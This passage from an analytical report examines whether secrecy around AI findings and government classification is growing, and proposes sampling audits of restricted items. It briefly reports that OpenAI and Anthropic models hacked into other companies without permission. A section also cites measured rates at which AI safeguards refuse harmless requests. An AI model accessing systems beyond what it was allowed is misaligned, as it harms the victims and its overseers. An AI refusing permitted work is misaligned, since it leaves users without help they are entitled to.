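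In September, 28 organisations made a similar request in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress was considering AI legislation and needed to know how the existing system worked, and warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

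The evidence for that last complaint is mixed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from its preview, while Forlini reports that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. Both could be true if officials invited a few small firms but left out most others. Outsiders can't settle the question without a published list of who has read the framework.

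The case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of the system than for others. Leaked test questions would spoil the test. A published threshold might tempt developers to aim just below it, though participating developers may learn roughly what it is anyway. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing which office answers a developer's request, how long it has to reply or whether the developer can appeal.

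The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it: which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an unpublished American rule could also reduce what testers in other countries learn about the same models.

### Three sets of cryptography findings

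AI companies made three announcements about cryptography in the second half of 2026 and handled each one differently.

| Announced | What the models found | Danger, as judged at the time | What the companies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms | None to systems in use | Anthropic announced the findings openly |
| 30 November | Theoretical results on lattice problems | No practical threat | Anthropic published four papers after private review |
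| 2 to 5 December | Weaknesses in some cryptography in use | No "immediate and widespread threat" | The existence of the weaknesses, but not the methods |

The July findings came from Claude Mythos Preview, and L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* describes them as no threat to systems in use. The November papers are about lattice problems, the mathematical problems behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic showed drafts to several outside cryptographers and the US government before it published. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) dates this sharing to November, so access to the drafts was probably restricted for weeks, not months.

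Even so, the secret partly leaked. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* gives a timeline. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Four days later, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled version of its title. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, and Anthropic published the paper that evening. Meanwhile, more than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which found that the main result fell far short of breaking current standards.

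Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Glazer has a point, because the rumours were worse than the results. Three of the four papers raised Anthropic's confidence in one family of lattice methods, so the company was withholding reassuring results as well as worrying ones. But Anthropic needed time to check whether the main result could become a practical threat. It might have prevented some of the panic by announcing a publication date as soon as the rumours began.

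The December case began on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption and to remove several methods it had not approved. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the guidance did not describe any of those methods as broken. It was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers or something else.

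The companies cleared up that confusion on 5 December, when they issued the joint statement reported in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The text OpenAI published explains that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The statement does not name the affected systems or the models that found the weaknesses.

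The companies said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is also a good reason to withhold the methods until defenders have acted, but it doesn't explain as well why the companies withheld the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders could use the dates to check the companies' claim that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and to see how long the government took to warn the public. The dates might also help a rival or a foreign government estimate how fast the companies' unreleased models are improving, but the companies did not give that reason.

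Outsiders also cannot check the judgment that the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat, which officials and AI companies repeated on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Any cryptographer can examine Anthropic's lattice papers and disagree with the company about how dangerous they are, but only the people who hold the December findings can assess them, and everyone else has to trust those people.

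The December statement also extended the restrictions beyond what the public can read about the findings to what customers can do with the models. Both companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also affect academic cryptographers, who test encryption methods by trying to break them. The companies did not say whether such researchers would be exempt.

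### Goldwasser's argument about slowing research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which appeared the day before the joint statement, distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, called responsible disclosure "essential" when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if people need time to fix them. But she opposed slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. She wrote that cryptography owes much of its strength to open research and peer review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories.

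OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in support of testing their own models. Her argument supports that testing, but it also implies that keeping the results secret is useful only for a limited time, since other people may find the same weaknesses. The new safeguards fit her argument less well than the testing. If they slow down outside cryptographers but not the companies' own researchers, they slow some of the legitimate research she wanted to protect.

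Goldwasser's argument is weaker against a temporary delay. Slowing research might not stop an adversary from finding a weakness, but it could postpone the discovery. If an adversary would otherwise find the weaknesses in 2029, a two-year delay would let most organisations upgrade first, assuming they meet the 2031 target. The benefit disappears if the adversary doesn't depend on the research being slowed. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but that doesn't make her argument any better or worse.

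The review group made a more specific proposal, asking AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This would help defenders choose well-tested systems without revealing any methods. But while weaknesses remain unfixed, a complete list of the systems that resisted would let readers work out which ones had not. For the December findings, the companies could reasonably wait to publish such a list until the upgrade is nearly finished.

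### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases like these can't show whether AI companies in general disclose less than they used to. The longest-running attempt to measure that is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the computing power used in training, and award one point for each yes.

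| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest | Source of the information |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 and 54 | Researchers searched public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 and 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14 and 95 | Companies' reports, or a search by the researchers |

Average openness scores rose 21 points and then fell steeply, and much of the rise came from the change in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and on average each company disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 questions, which is enough to account for most of the rise. The public gained because the companies published this information, but some of them might have been just as willing to answer in 2023 if anyone had asked.

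The fall to 40 is even harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the questions for the 2025 edition and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Suppose, for example, that a company answers yes to 50 of the 100 questions. If the researchers replace 20 of those 50 with questions it doesn't answer, its score falls to 30, even though it publishes as much as before.

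The companies in the index also changed. Midjourney and xAI entered in 2025 with 14 points each, the lowest scores that year. Without them the average would have been about 45, so they account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost. The developers of StarCoder, who had the top score in 2024, were no longer included. Comparing one company's scores over time avoids this problem, but the questions still changed. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a drop too large to dismiss, but the published totals alone don't show how much of it came from Meta's own behaviour.

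The researchers could largely solve this by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions, at least where the old reports contain enough information. Even then, the total would be a poor measure of secrecy about dangerous capabilities, because only some of the questions concern what a model can do and what risks it poses. Others cover training data, labour, energy and how the company distributes the model. A company that published every dangerous finding could still score badly on these other questions, and one that hid its findings could gain points by describing its data in detail.

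### Rules against publishing

Some organisations have announced in advance that they will publish less. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that most of its new results would stay internal unless the institute explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that its work on AI safety might also help people build more powerful AI. In December 2020 it reported that the research had made too little progress, and by 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication. The secrecy policy therefore covered much less of MIRI's work, but the change of focus didn't oblige anyone to publish the old results.

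Conjecture, a London start-up, published a policy on hazardous information in July 2022. It sorted projects into public, private and secret, and allowed only specific people to know about a secret project. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how many projects were secret, or whether the share rose. Both organisations published their policies, but the White House has not published its framework.

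In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also gave early notice that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its founders had encouraged researchers to publish in 2015. OpenAI did later publish less about how it builds models. In 2020 it disclosed the number of parameters in GPT-3 and the main sources of its training data. It omitted both from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, along with the computing power used in training, and gave competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

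OpenAI disclosed less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3, which was a real loss of information, but it disclosed more about the harm the new model could do. It published a long document about GPT-4's dangers, including the results of tests by outside experts, and had published nothing so detailed about GPT-3's. Anyone who counted only the missing technical details would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had become more secretive about everything.

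In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to require approval from more people before researchers could publish. This restriction also seems to concern know-how that rivals could use more than dangerous findings. The embargo has a fixed length, unlike most of the AI restrictions described so far, so people inside the company could check whether papers come out when it ends.

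### Findings that companies still publish

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies still disclose a good deal, including some embarrassing things. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had done something similar three times, as Forlini notes. The public learned something important from these disclosures about what the models could do without permission. But the disclosures are weaker evidence of voluntary openness than they seem, because the victims could have made the incidents public themselves. If a test stays inside a company, there is no victim to report a dangerous result.

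OpenAI was under no such pressure in October, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It kept the model restricted but showed in detail what the model could do. Results like these are easy to publish because most pure mathematics is no help in an attack and impressive results are good advertising. The manuscripts show that OpenAI discloses some of what its unreleased models find, but they are little evidence of how it treats dangerous or unflattering findings.

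The lattice papers are a better test, because Anthropic had some reason to think they might be dangerous. It held them back, checked them, and published them once it judged them safe. We would expect this if the company restricts findings according to their danger. But one case can't establish the pattern, and Anthropic made the safety judgment itself, though the outside cryptographers had also seen the drafts.

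### Which series show growing secrecy

| Series | Direction | Does it show growing secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Government rules for testing models | A classified test and an unpublished framework since June 2026 | Yes, for the rules; unclear for the results |
| How leading developers build their models | Fewer details since GPT-3 | Yes, but mostly about know-how, and partly for commercial reasons |
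| Transparency Index | Average of 37, then 58, then 40 | No, because the questions, companies and method changed |
| Cryptography findings | Methods withheld in December but not in November | No, because the findings were also more dangerous |
| Non-disclosure policies | A few announced rules | No, because nobody outside can count what they cover |

A "yes" in this table means that the public is told less, which is not enough to show upward drift. Models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, so a classified cyber test might have been justified by 2026 even if it would have been excessive earlier. The unpublished framework is the best candidate for drift, since it is unclassified and the White House has given no reason for withholding it. But it is only one document, and officials could remove it from the list by publishing it.

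The cryptography findings will become more informative with time. If OpenAI and Anthropic publish the methods once most organisations have upgraded, they will have lifted the restriction as the danger fell. If they still withhold the methods several years later, when the affected systems are largely out of use, they will need a different reason, such as protecting old messages that an adversary has already intercepted.

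## Sampling restricted items to measure error

An auditor can estimate how often restrictions are mistaken by drawing a random sample of restricted items and having someone judge each one afresh. This is faster than waiting to see whether OpenAI and Anthropic publish their cryptographic methods, which would take years and settle only one case. American officials have done something like this with classified documents for decades. Their results are less useful than one would expect from so much work, mostly because reviewers often checked whether a document was labelled correctly, not whether it needed to be secret.

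### What the inspectors general found

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies, to evaluate classification at their agencies at least twice. They had to assess whether the agency had adopted and followed the classification rules, and to identify practices that might be causing persistent misclassification (Springs, 2016, *Second Evaluation under Public Law 111-258*). Neither task requires estimating what share of secrets are unnecessary.

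The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE), covers reviews of 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016. The reviewers read 3,797 documents and emails and found mistakes almost everywhere, but mostly in the markings, such as missing labels to show which paragraphs were secret.

| Agency and year | Items reviewed | Over-classified | Marking and other errors |
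|---|---:|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | 23 (10%), including other misclassification | 70% of documents |
| USAID, 2013 | 21 | None | 16 documents (76%) |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 | At most 17 (7%) | 153 marking errors |
| Transportation, 2016 | 70 | About 3.5% and 7.5% in two components | 47 documents (67%) |
| Treasury, 2016 | 108 | Not given | 97 decisions (90%) |

CIGIE describes all 17 of Energy's documents as over-classified. But it says elsewhere that their errors included wrong declassification instructions, so fewer than 17 may have been over-classified.

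Courthouse News reported 357 marking errors in a sample of 141 Justice Department documents, but DOJ OIG (2013), the department's inspector general, found no sign of widespread misclassification. The system therefore looks much worse if an audit counts every error than if it counts only unnecessary secrets.

Careless marking can create unnecessary secrets. The State Department's inspector general found one over-classified document among 34. It was a telegram whose author had copied the markings from an earlier one, although the new text contained nothing secret. An Energy Department email system marked every message with the highest classification level the system was authorised to carry, regardless of content. An AI developer could make the same mistake by labelling every test report "internal only" by default.

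The over-classification rates in the table are close to the 1% to 10% that the government's own overseers once estimated, and far below the 90% that congressional staff suggested. But the samples were small. If the State Department's 34 documents were a random sample, finding one error is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 15%. Finding no errors in USAID's 21 documents is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%.

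What the reviewers looked for also matters. Six of the 13 inspectors general did not address over-classification in 2013, and nine did not in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that the Defense review mainly examined how officials classified information, because there was no agreed definition of over-classification. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general noticed a scientific report that was classified even though it included doubts that releasing some of the data would threaten security. Under the rules, officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt. The inspector general accepted the agency security office's explanation of the threat.

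A larger sample doesn't help if reviewers check the wrong thing. The CIA reviewed 2,614 of its own documents, and its *FY 2015 Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data Report* (2015) identified the labelling of individual paragraphs as a continuing weakness.

Many agencies also chose their samples badly. The classification rules require them to review representative samples of their own decisions, but inspectors general found problems with these self-inspections at 10 of the 13 agencies in both years. The State Department left out Top Secret documents. One part of the Transportation Department reviewed none of the 206 classified documents it had produced over three years. USAID did not check the computer system where it made most of its classification decisions. Reviewing more of the same documents would not have corrected these omissions.

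### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has also reviewed documents itself. Its *1991 Annual Report* gives an error rate of 8%, based on 164 discrepancies, which implies a sample of about 2,000 documents. Some documents had more than one discrepancy, so the share with any error was below 8%. Few documents were over-classified, which ISOO thought challenged a widely held assumption.

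ISOO came closer to auditing whether restrictions were needed after a researcher complained that records were disappearing from the open shelves of the National Archives. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records because they believed the records contained secrets or should be checked by another agency. The audit team examined 1,353 of these and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn and 12% were questionable.

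The 24% is the share of the sample and a poor estimate for all the withdrawn records, because ISOO sampled small groups much more heavily than large ones.

| Group | Withdrawn | Sampled | Clearly inappropriate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 32% |
| CIA, files behind a researcher's online collection | 254 | 138 | 13% |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 8% |
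| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 0% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 100% |

Weighting each group by its size gives

(32% × 3,147 + 13% × 254 + 8% × 17,702 + 0% × 816 + 100% × 134) ÷ 22,053 ≈ 12%,

or half the unweighted figure. The FEMA records account for 10 of the original 24 percentage points. ISOO counted all of them as inappropriate because the rules at the time forbade reclassifying released records, even though some may have deserved secrecy. ISOO did not sample three other groups, which held the remaining 3,262 records.

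The audit is weak evidence about ordinary new secrets, because it covered records that agencies had singled out to withdraw from public access, nearly all of them more than 25 years old. The Federation of American Scientists therefore went too far in *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) when it treated the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government.

The sample wasn't fully random either. When a box was missing, the team took the next relevant one on the shelf. The team planned its Air Force sample believing that 8,868 records had been withdrawn, but later learned of a list of 17,702.

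ISOO's test was also lenient in that it accepted a withdrawal if any information in the record met the standard. In the group from the online collection, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because a CIA official's name was on the list of recipients. An agency could have blacked out the name and kept the rest of the record public.

An audit's result depends on the question the auditor asks. ISOO approved 98% of the withdrawals it sampled at the Kennedy Library. But the agencies responsible for the information had by then decided on 466 of the library's 816 records, and 423 of those were back on the shelves in whole or in part. An auditor therefore needs to ask both whether a record contains anything that must stay secret and how much of it could be released.

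### Why appeals give a different answer

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people whose declassification requests an agency has refused. It has released at least some more material from most of the documents it has ruled on, a far higher rate of correction than the inspectors general found.

Both results can be right. In an invented example, an agency holds 10,000 classified documents, of which 500 (5%) should be public. Researchers appeal the classification of 100 documents they have good reason to think are harmless, and 60 of them are. A perfect panel would reverse the agency in 60% of cases, even though only 5% of the agency's secrets were unnecessary. The real panel's record also counts the release of one more paragraph as a partial reversal. Appeals are good at finding mistakes that somebody cares about, but the reversal rate can't be applied to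 documents nobody has asked for.

The same caution applies to AI findings that companies withheld and then published under pressure, because the cases outsiders hear about are those where withholding is most likely to look excessive.

### A design for restricted AI items

Navaie (2026) proposes parts of a better audit in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He suggests that whenever a committee restricts AI safety research, it should record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction would be enough, and when to reconsider. A public log would show that the restriction exists without revealing the content. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would review it. Navaie also wants journals and funders to check randomly chosen papers against the data and code their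 authors promised. He does not propose randomly reviewing the restricted material, but his log would give an auditor a list to sample from.

In 2006 ISOO's director asked agencies to review classified information in that way, by routinely sampling current secrets to check whether the decisions to classify them were valid. The steps below combine these two ideas with standard survey methods.

The developer or agency enters every restricted item in a register on the day it imposes the restriction, recording the kind of item, the reason for the restriction and an initial danger rating. The auditor then sorts the register into groups (strata) by kind and danger. One stratum might contain prompts that bring out hidden cyber abilities, and another might contain test results that suggest only a minor risk. The auditor can sample a larger share of a small but dangerous stratum, as long as the final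 calculation weights each stratum by its true size.

The auditor selects the restricted items at random, because the holder could otherwise pick its most defensible decisions. Reviewers receive these items mixed with released ones, with the markings and original decisions removed from all of them. They will sometimes recognise a famous finding, but for most items they won't know which answer would contradict the holder's decision.

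At least two reviewers judge each item separately. When Navaie had a second person score three papers against his standards, the two agreed on 83% of 24 ratings. For restricted items, reviewers should say whether the decision was right given what the holder knew at the time, whether the restriction is still needed, and whether the holder could release part of the item.

### Working the numbers

Suppose the auditor draws 60 items at random from a register of several thousand, and reviewers judge that 12 should not be restricted (these figures are also invented). The estimated rate of over-restriction is 12 ÷ 60 = 20%. Another draw would have given a somewhat different count, so the auditor should report a range. Navaie uses the Wilson interval, which suits small samples:

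(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share (0.2), n is the number of items (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 12% to 32%.

That range covers only the luck of the draw and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the wrongly restricted items and clear 90% of the sound decisions, which means they raise a false alarm over the other 10%. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests in the same way:

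corrected rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
= (20% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) ≈ 14%.

At that rate, about 9 of the 60 items are wrongly restricted, and reviewers catch 7 of them. They also wrongly flag 5 of the other 51, which brings the number of flagged items back to 12. A developer that released all 12 based on this review would probably release about 5 that it was right to withhold, so each flagged item needs a second review.

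Applying the same correction to both ends of the interval widens it to about 3% to 31%. The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound decisions, the corrected rate is zero, and their own mistakes could account for every item they flagged. The auditor therefore has to measure how often the reviewers are wrong, for example by adding test items that a larger panel has already examined at length. The panel can be wrong too, and its errors would make the correction less accurate.

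A sample of 60 can show that over-restriction is neither negligible nor nearly universal, but it is too small to detect drift. If reviewers flagged 20% of one year's sample and 30% of the next, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 30%, the auditor would need about 290 items each year. A developer that holds only 40 restricted findings should have reviewers look at all of them.

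### Why the audit needs released items

An audit for need has to cover released items too, because mistakes there can do more harm even when they are rarer. Suppose 100 of a developer's 500 restricted items (20%) should have been released, and 40 of its 2,000 released items (2%) should have been restricted. If a wrongful release does ten times as much harm on average as a wrongful restriction, the 40 wrongful releases did four times as much harm in total as the 100 wrongful restrictions. An audit that reported only the 20% error rate would push the developer to loosen its rule, even though the wrongful releases were the more urgent problem.

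A matching sample of 60 released items would often be too small for this. If the true error rate were 2%, the sample would contain no mistakes about 30% of the time. It usually has to be larger, which is easier to arrange because released items are no longer secret.

The withdrawn archive records come from a rare search of released material for mistakes. In 2005 the CIA examined about 50,000 pages on the open shelves and had 1,243 withdrawn, or 2.5%. ISOO agreed that most of the withdrawn records it sampled from this search contained classified information. The CIA picked these files because it suspected a problem, so the rate elsewhere was probably lower. The search shows that an institution can release too much and restrict too much at the same time.

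### Separating stricter judgement from greater danger

If reviewers want to restrict more items every year, either the items have become more dangerous or the reviewers have become stricter. Exam boards repeat some questions to find out whether students have improved or the test has become easier. An auditor can do the same by mixing a fixed set of old items into each year's review.

| Share that reviewers would restrict (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 3 |
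|---|---:|---:|
| The same 100 old items | 30% | 45% |
| 100 new items | 40% | 70% |

The old items have not changed, so the 15-point rise in the first row comes from stricter judgement. If reviewers became stricter about new items to the same degree, stricter judgement explains 15 of the 30 points in the second row, and more dangerous material explains the other 15. Only the part due to stricter judgement could be upward drift, and even that part may be justified if reviewers have learned of a danger they used to overlook.

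The fixed set also needs fewer items than fresh samples would. Suppose 18 of the 100 old items moved from "release" to "restrict" and 3 moved the other way. The net change of 15 points then has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, compared with about 13 for two separate samples of 100.

Standards change in practice, and not always towards secrecy. The Air Force revised its declassification guide several times while it was withdrawing records, and each revision allowed more to be released. ISOO judged the records by the latest version, so some of the withdrawals it called inappropriate may have been correct when the Air Force made them.

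The method works only if reviewers judge the old items as of a fixed date, using a file of what was known then. Otherwise an old finding may look safer because everyone now has the software patch, or more dangerous because a new model can use it. The auditor should also change the reviewers each year, since people who remember their earlier answers tend to repeat them.

### How often AI safeguards block legitimate requests

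Automatic safeguards are the nearest AI case with measured error rates, because they make enough decisions for their errors to be counted. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers, which screened conversations for help with dangerous weapons, raised the share of ordinary customer requests that its model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct, so the classifiers increased wrongful refusals by at most that amount.

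*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, found a much higher rate using 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% outright. Neither figure describes current models, and they measure different things, since Anthropic used ordinary traffic and *XSTest* used prompts written to be likely to cause mistakes. The gap resembles the one between the inspectors general and the appeals panel.

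A small average rise in refusals can affect a few users heavily. If 2% of requests concern computer security, and all the extra refusals fall on those, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means the model newly refuses almost one in five security requests. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which blocked harmless coding requests more often, raises the same concern. An auditor could draw random samples of blocked and allowed requests, have security specialists judge them blind, and report the results separately for each kind of user.

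These audits are easier than audits of withheld findings because the developer's servers log every request. They also measure something narrower, because a customer whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it or use another model, while people can't ask for a withheld finding if they don't know it exists.

### Incomplete registers

A random sample from an incomplete register says nothing about the missing items. Some will be missing by accident, and a holder with something to hide can simply leave it out. Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor can use the same idea. Suppose the register lists 200 items, and an independent search of test logs finds 50 restricted items, of which 40 are in the register. The estimated total is

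200 × 50 ÷ 40 = 250,

so about 50 items are missing. This assumes that the two lists are independent. If the most sensitive items are missing from both the register and the logs, the true total is higher.

### Reviewers who share the original bias

Fresh reviewers may have the same habits as the people they are checking. HuffPost (2014) quoted a CIA spokesman as saying that the agency's inspector general had found no over-classification in a sample of finished intelligence reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *Clapper told Congress over-classification in 2010 is problem* (2015), the inspector general for the whole intelligence community concluded that five agencies had kept nothing secret unnecessarily. At his 2010 Senate confirmation hearing to become director of national intelligence, James Clapper had said that intelligence agencies tended to over-classify. The agencies may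 have improved, or the inspectors may have adopted the agencies' view of what needs protecting. Inspectors may also have felt pressure. Aftergood (2013), in *Inspectors General Assess Agency Classification Activity*, warned that an honest review could set them against senior officials who habitually over-classified.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out, since two people with the same bias will agree. Replacing them with an AI system wouldn't rule it out either. Klein reports that the State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used the models to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. Such a system could apply a standard consistently to far more items than people could read, but it would be too cautious if the people it learned from were too cautious.

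A better check is to compare reviewers' predictions with what happens. Reviewers could write down what harm they expect from releasing each item and how likely it is. Some of those items will later leak or be officially released. If reviewers gave each of 100 such items a 20% chance of causing noticeable harm within two years, about 20 should have done so. If only one did, the reviewers were far too cautious. Harm can be hard to trace, though. Holders also release the safest items first, so an auditor should compare items with similar predictions.

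### Rare catastrophic errors

Sampling is a poor way to find mistakes that are very rare and very harmful. If one released item in 1,000 could help someone cause a disaster, a random sample of 60 will miss every such item 94% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding no errors in 60 items shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%, which is not enough assurance when a single error could be catastrophic.

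The auditor should therefore use random samples to measure the ordinary error rate, while specialists examine every item in the most dangerous stratum, preferably before release. This works only if the initial danger rating is roughly right, so the auditor should also sample the strata rated harmless and have reviewers look specifically for items that belong in the most dangerous one.

### Added exposure of secrets

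Every reviewer could leak a secret, and the register is a target because it lists all the secrets. The holder can reduce both risks by recording only a code number and broad category for each item in the register, and by having cleared reviewers read the items on the holder's premises. Reviewers who sample 60 items from a register of 3,000 see only 2% of the secrets.

Correcting mistakes creates a different risk. Klein warns that an adversary could learn a great deal by comparing a redacted document with a later, less redacted version, because an AI model could learn from the pair what officials tend to hide. An audit that led a holder to reissue its redacted reports would produce many such pairs. ISOO raised a related concern in 2006 that withdrawing an old record could draw attention to it. The holder can publish the error rates without reissuing any reports. Before it reissues a report,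 it can test whether a model given both versions gets better at guessing the remaining redactions in other reports.

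## Periodic review and sunset dates

An audit can show that a restriction is no longer needed, but it doesn't end the restriction. A restriction with a sunset date expires on that date unless someone renews it, while one with only a review date continues until someone ends it.

Suppose an agency has 100 restricted findings due for a decision this year but time to consider only 40 (the figures are invented). The other 60 stay restricted if the agency uses review dates, but their restrictions end if it uses sunset dates. If officials would judge the 40 the same way in both cases, the choice affects only the findings they don't consider, which could be most of them in a busy agency.

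### Five-yearly reviews of classification guides

A classification guide lists which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and for how long. Staff who reuse classified material rely on these guides, so correcting a guide can prevent many mistakes. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, requires agencies that create secrets to review their guides at least every five years (ISOO, 2023). They did so in 2012, 2017 and 2022.

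The 2012 figures below come from the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012) and from the *Final Report on Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012) by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) collected most of the 2017 figures, and the rest come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The last row is from the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022).

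| Year | Agency | Guides reviewed | Cancelled or merged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2012 | All 25 agencies | 3,103 | 869 (28%) |
| 2012 | NRO | 67 | 37 (55%) |
| 2017 | Navy | 936 | 515 (55%) |
| 2017 | Army | 486 | 77 (16%) |
| 2017 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 189 | 29 (15%) |
| 2017 | ODNI | 73 | 13 (18%) |
| 2022 | Department of Defense | 2,139 | 375 (18%) |

These cuts may overstate how much secrecy has fallen, because an agency can reduce its number of guides by merging them. In 2022 the NSA was merging 150 guides, which contained 3,500 decisions about what to classify, into four. That would remove 97% of its guides even if every fact in them stayed secret.

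The Department of Defense reported that it lengthened only three classification periods, shortened one, and neither added nor removed any exemption from automatic declassification. ODNI changed no classification periods in 2017. The Defense form has a line for the number of guides cancelled but none for the number of facts declassified. Reviewers report only whether they considered declassifying any. An agency could therefore complete the review and report a large reduction in guides without releasing any information.

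Even the counts of guides are uncertain. Subtracting the Defense Department's cuts from its starting total leaves 1,764 guides, but the department reported 1,810. ODNI cancelled 12 of its 73 guides, merged another, and still reported 73 active ones. Both agencies may have issued new guides in the meantime, in which case the cuts overstate the net reduction.

The reviews did some good. Cancelling an obsolete guide stops people from copying its markings into new documents. In 2012 the Energy Department also reduced the number of subjects it exempted from automatic declassification, which could open records to the public sooner. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, now records for each classified entry in its guide what damage disclosure would do and how staff can discuss the subject without revealing the secret. Later reviewers can check that reasoning.

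A five-year review cycle is slow for AI. The Defense Department submitted its 2022 review six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is not due until 2027. The department had considered a single classification guide for all its AI work but decided that keeping one up to date would take too many resources and slow development, so it recommended general principles instead. The geospatial agency publishes a new version of its guide about every six months, so a faster cycle is possible, at least for an agency with one consolidated guide.

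### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also relies on review. Its *Evaluation and Review* article requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to amend the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission must also report publicly on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. If the Commission proposes no changes, the rules stay as they are.

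Some of the questions the Commission must review favour expanding the restrictions. By August 2028 it must report on whether to extend the categories of high-risk uses or add new ones. It must also assess whether the AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has enough powers and resources. It doesn't have to consider dropping a category in those reports. The yearly assessment is more open, since an amendment could remove a use from the list as well as add one.

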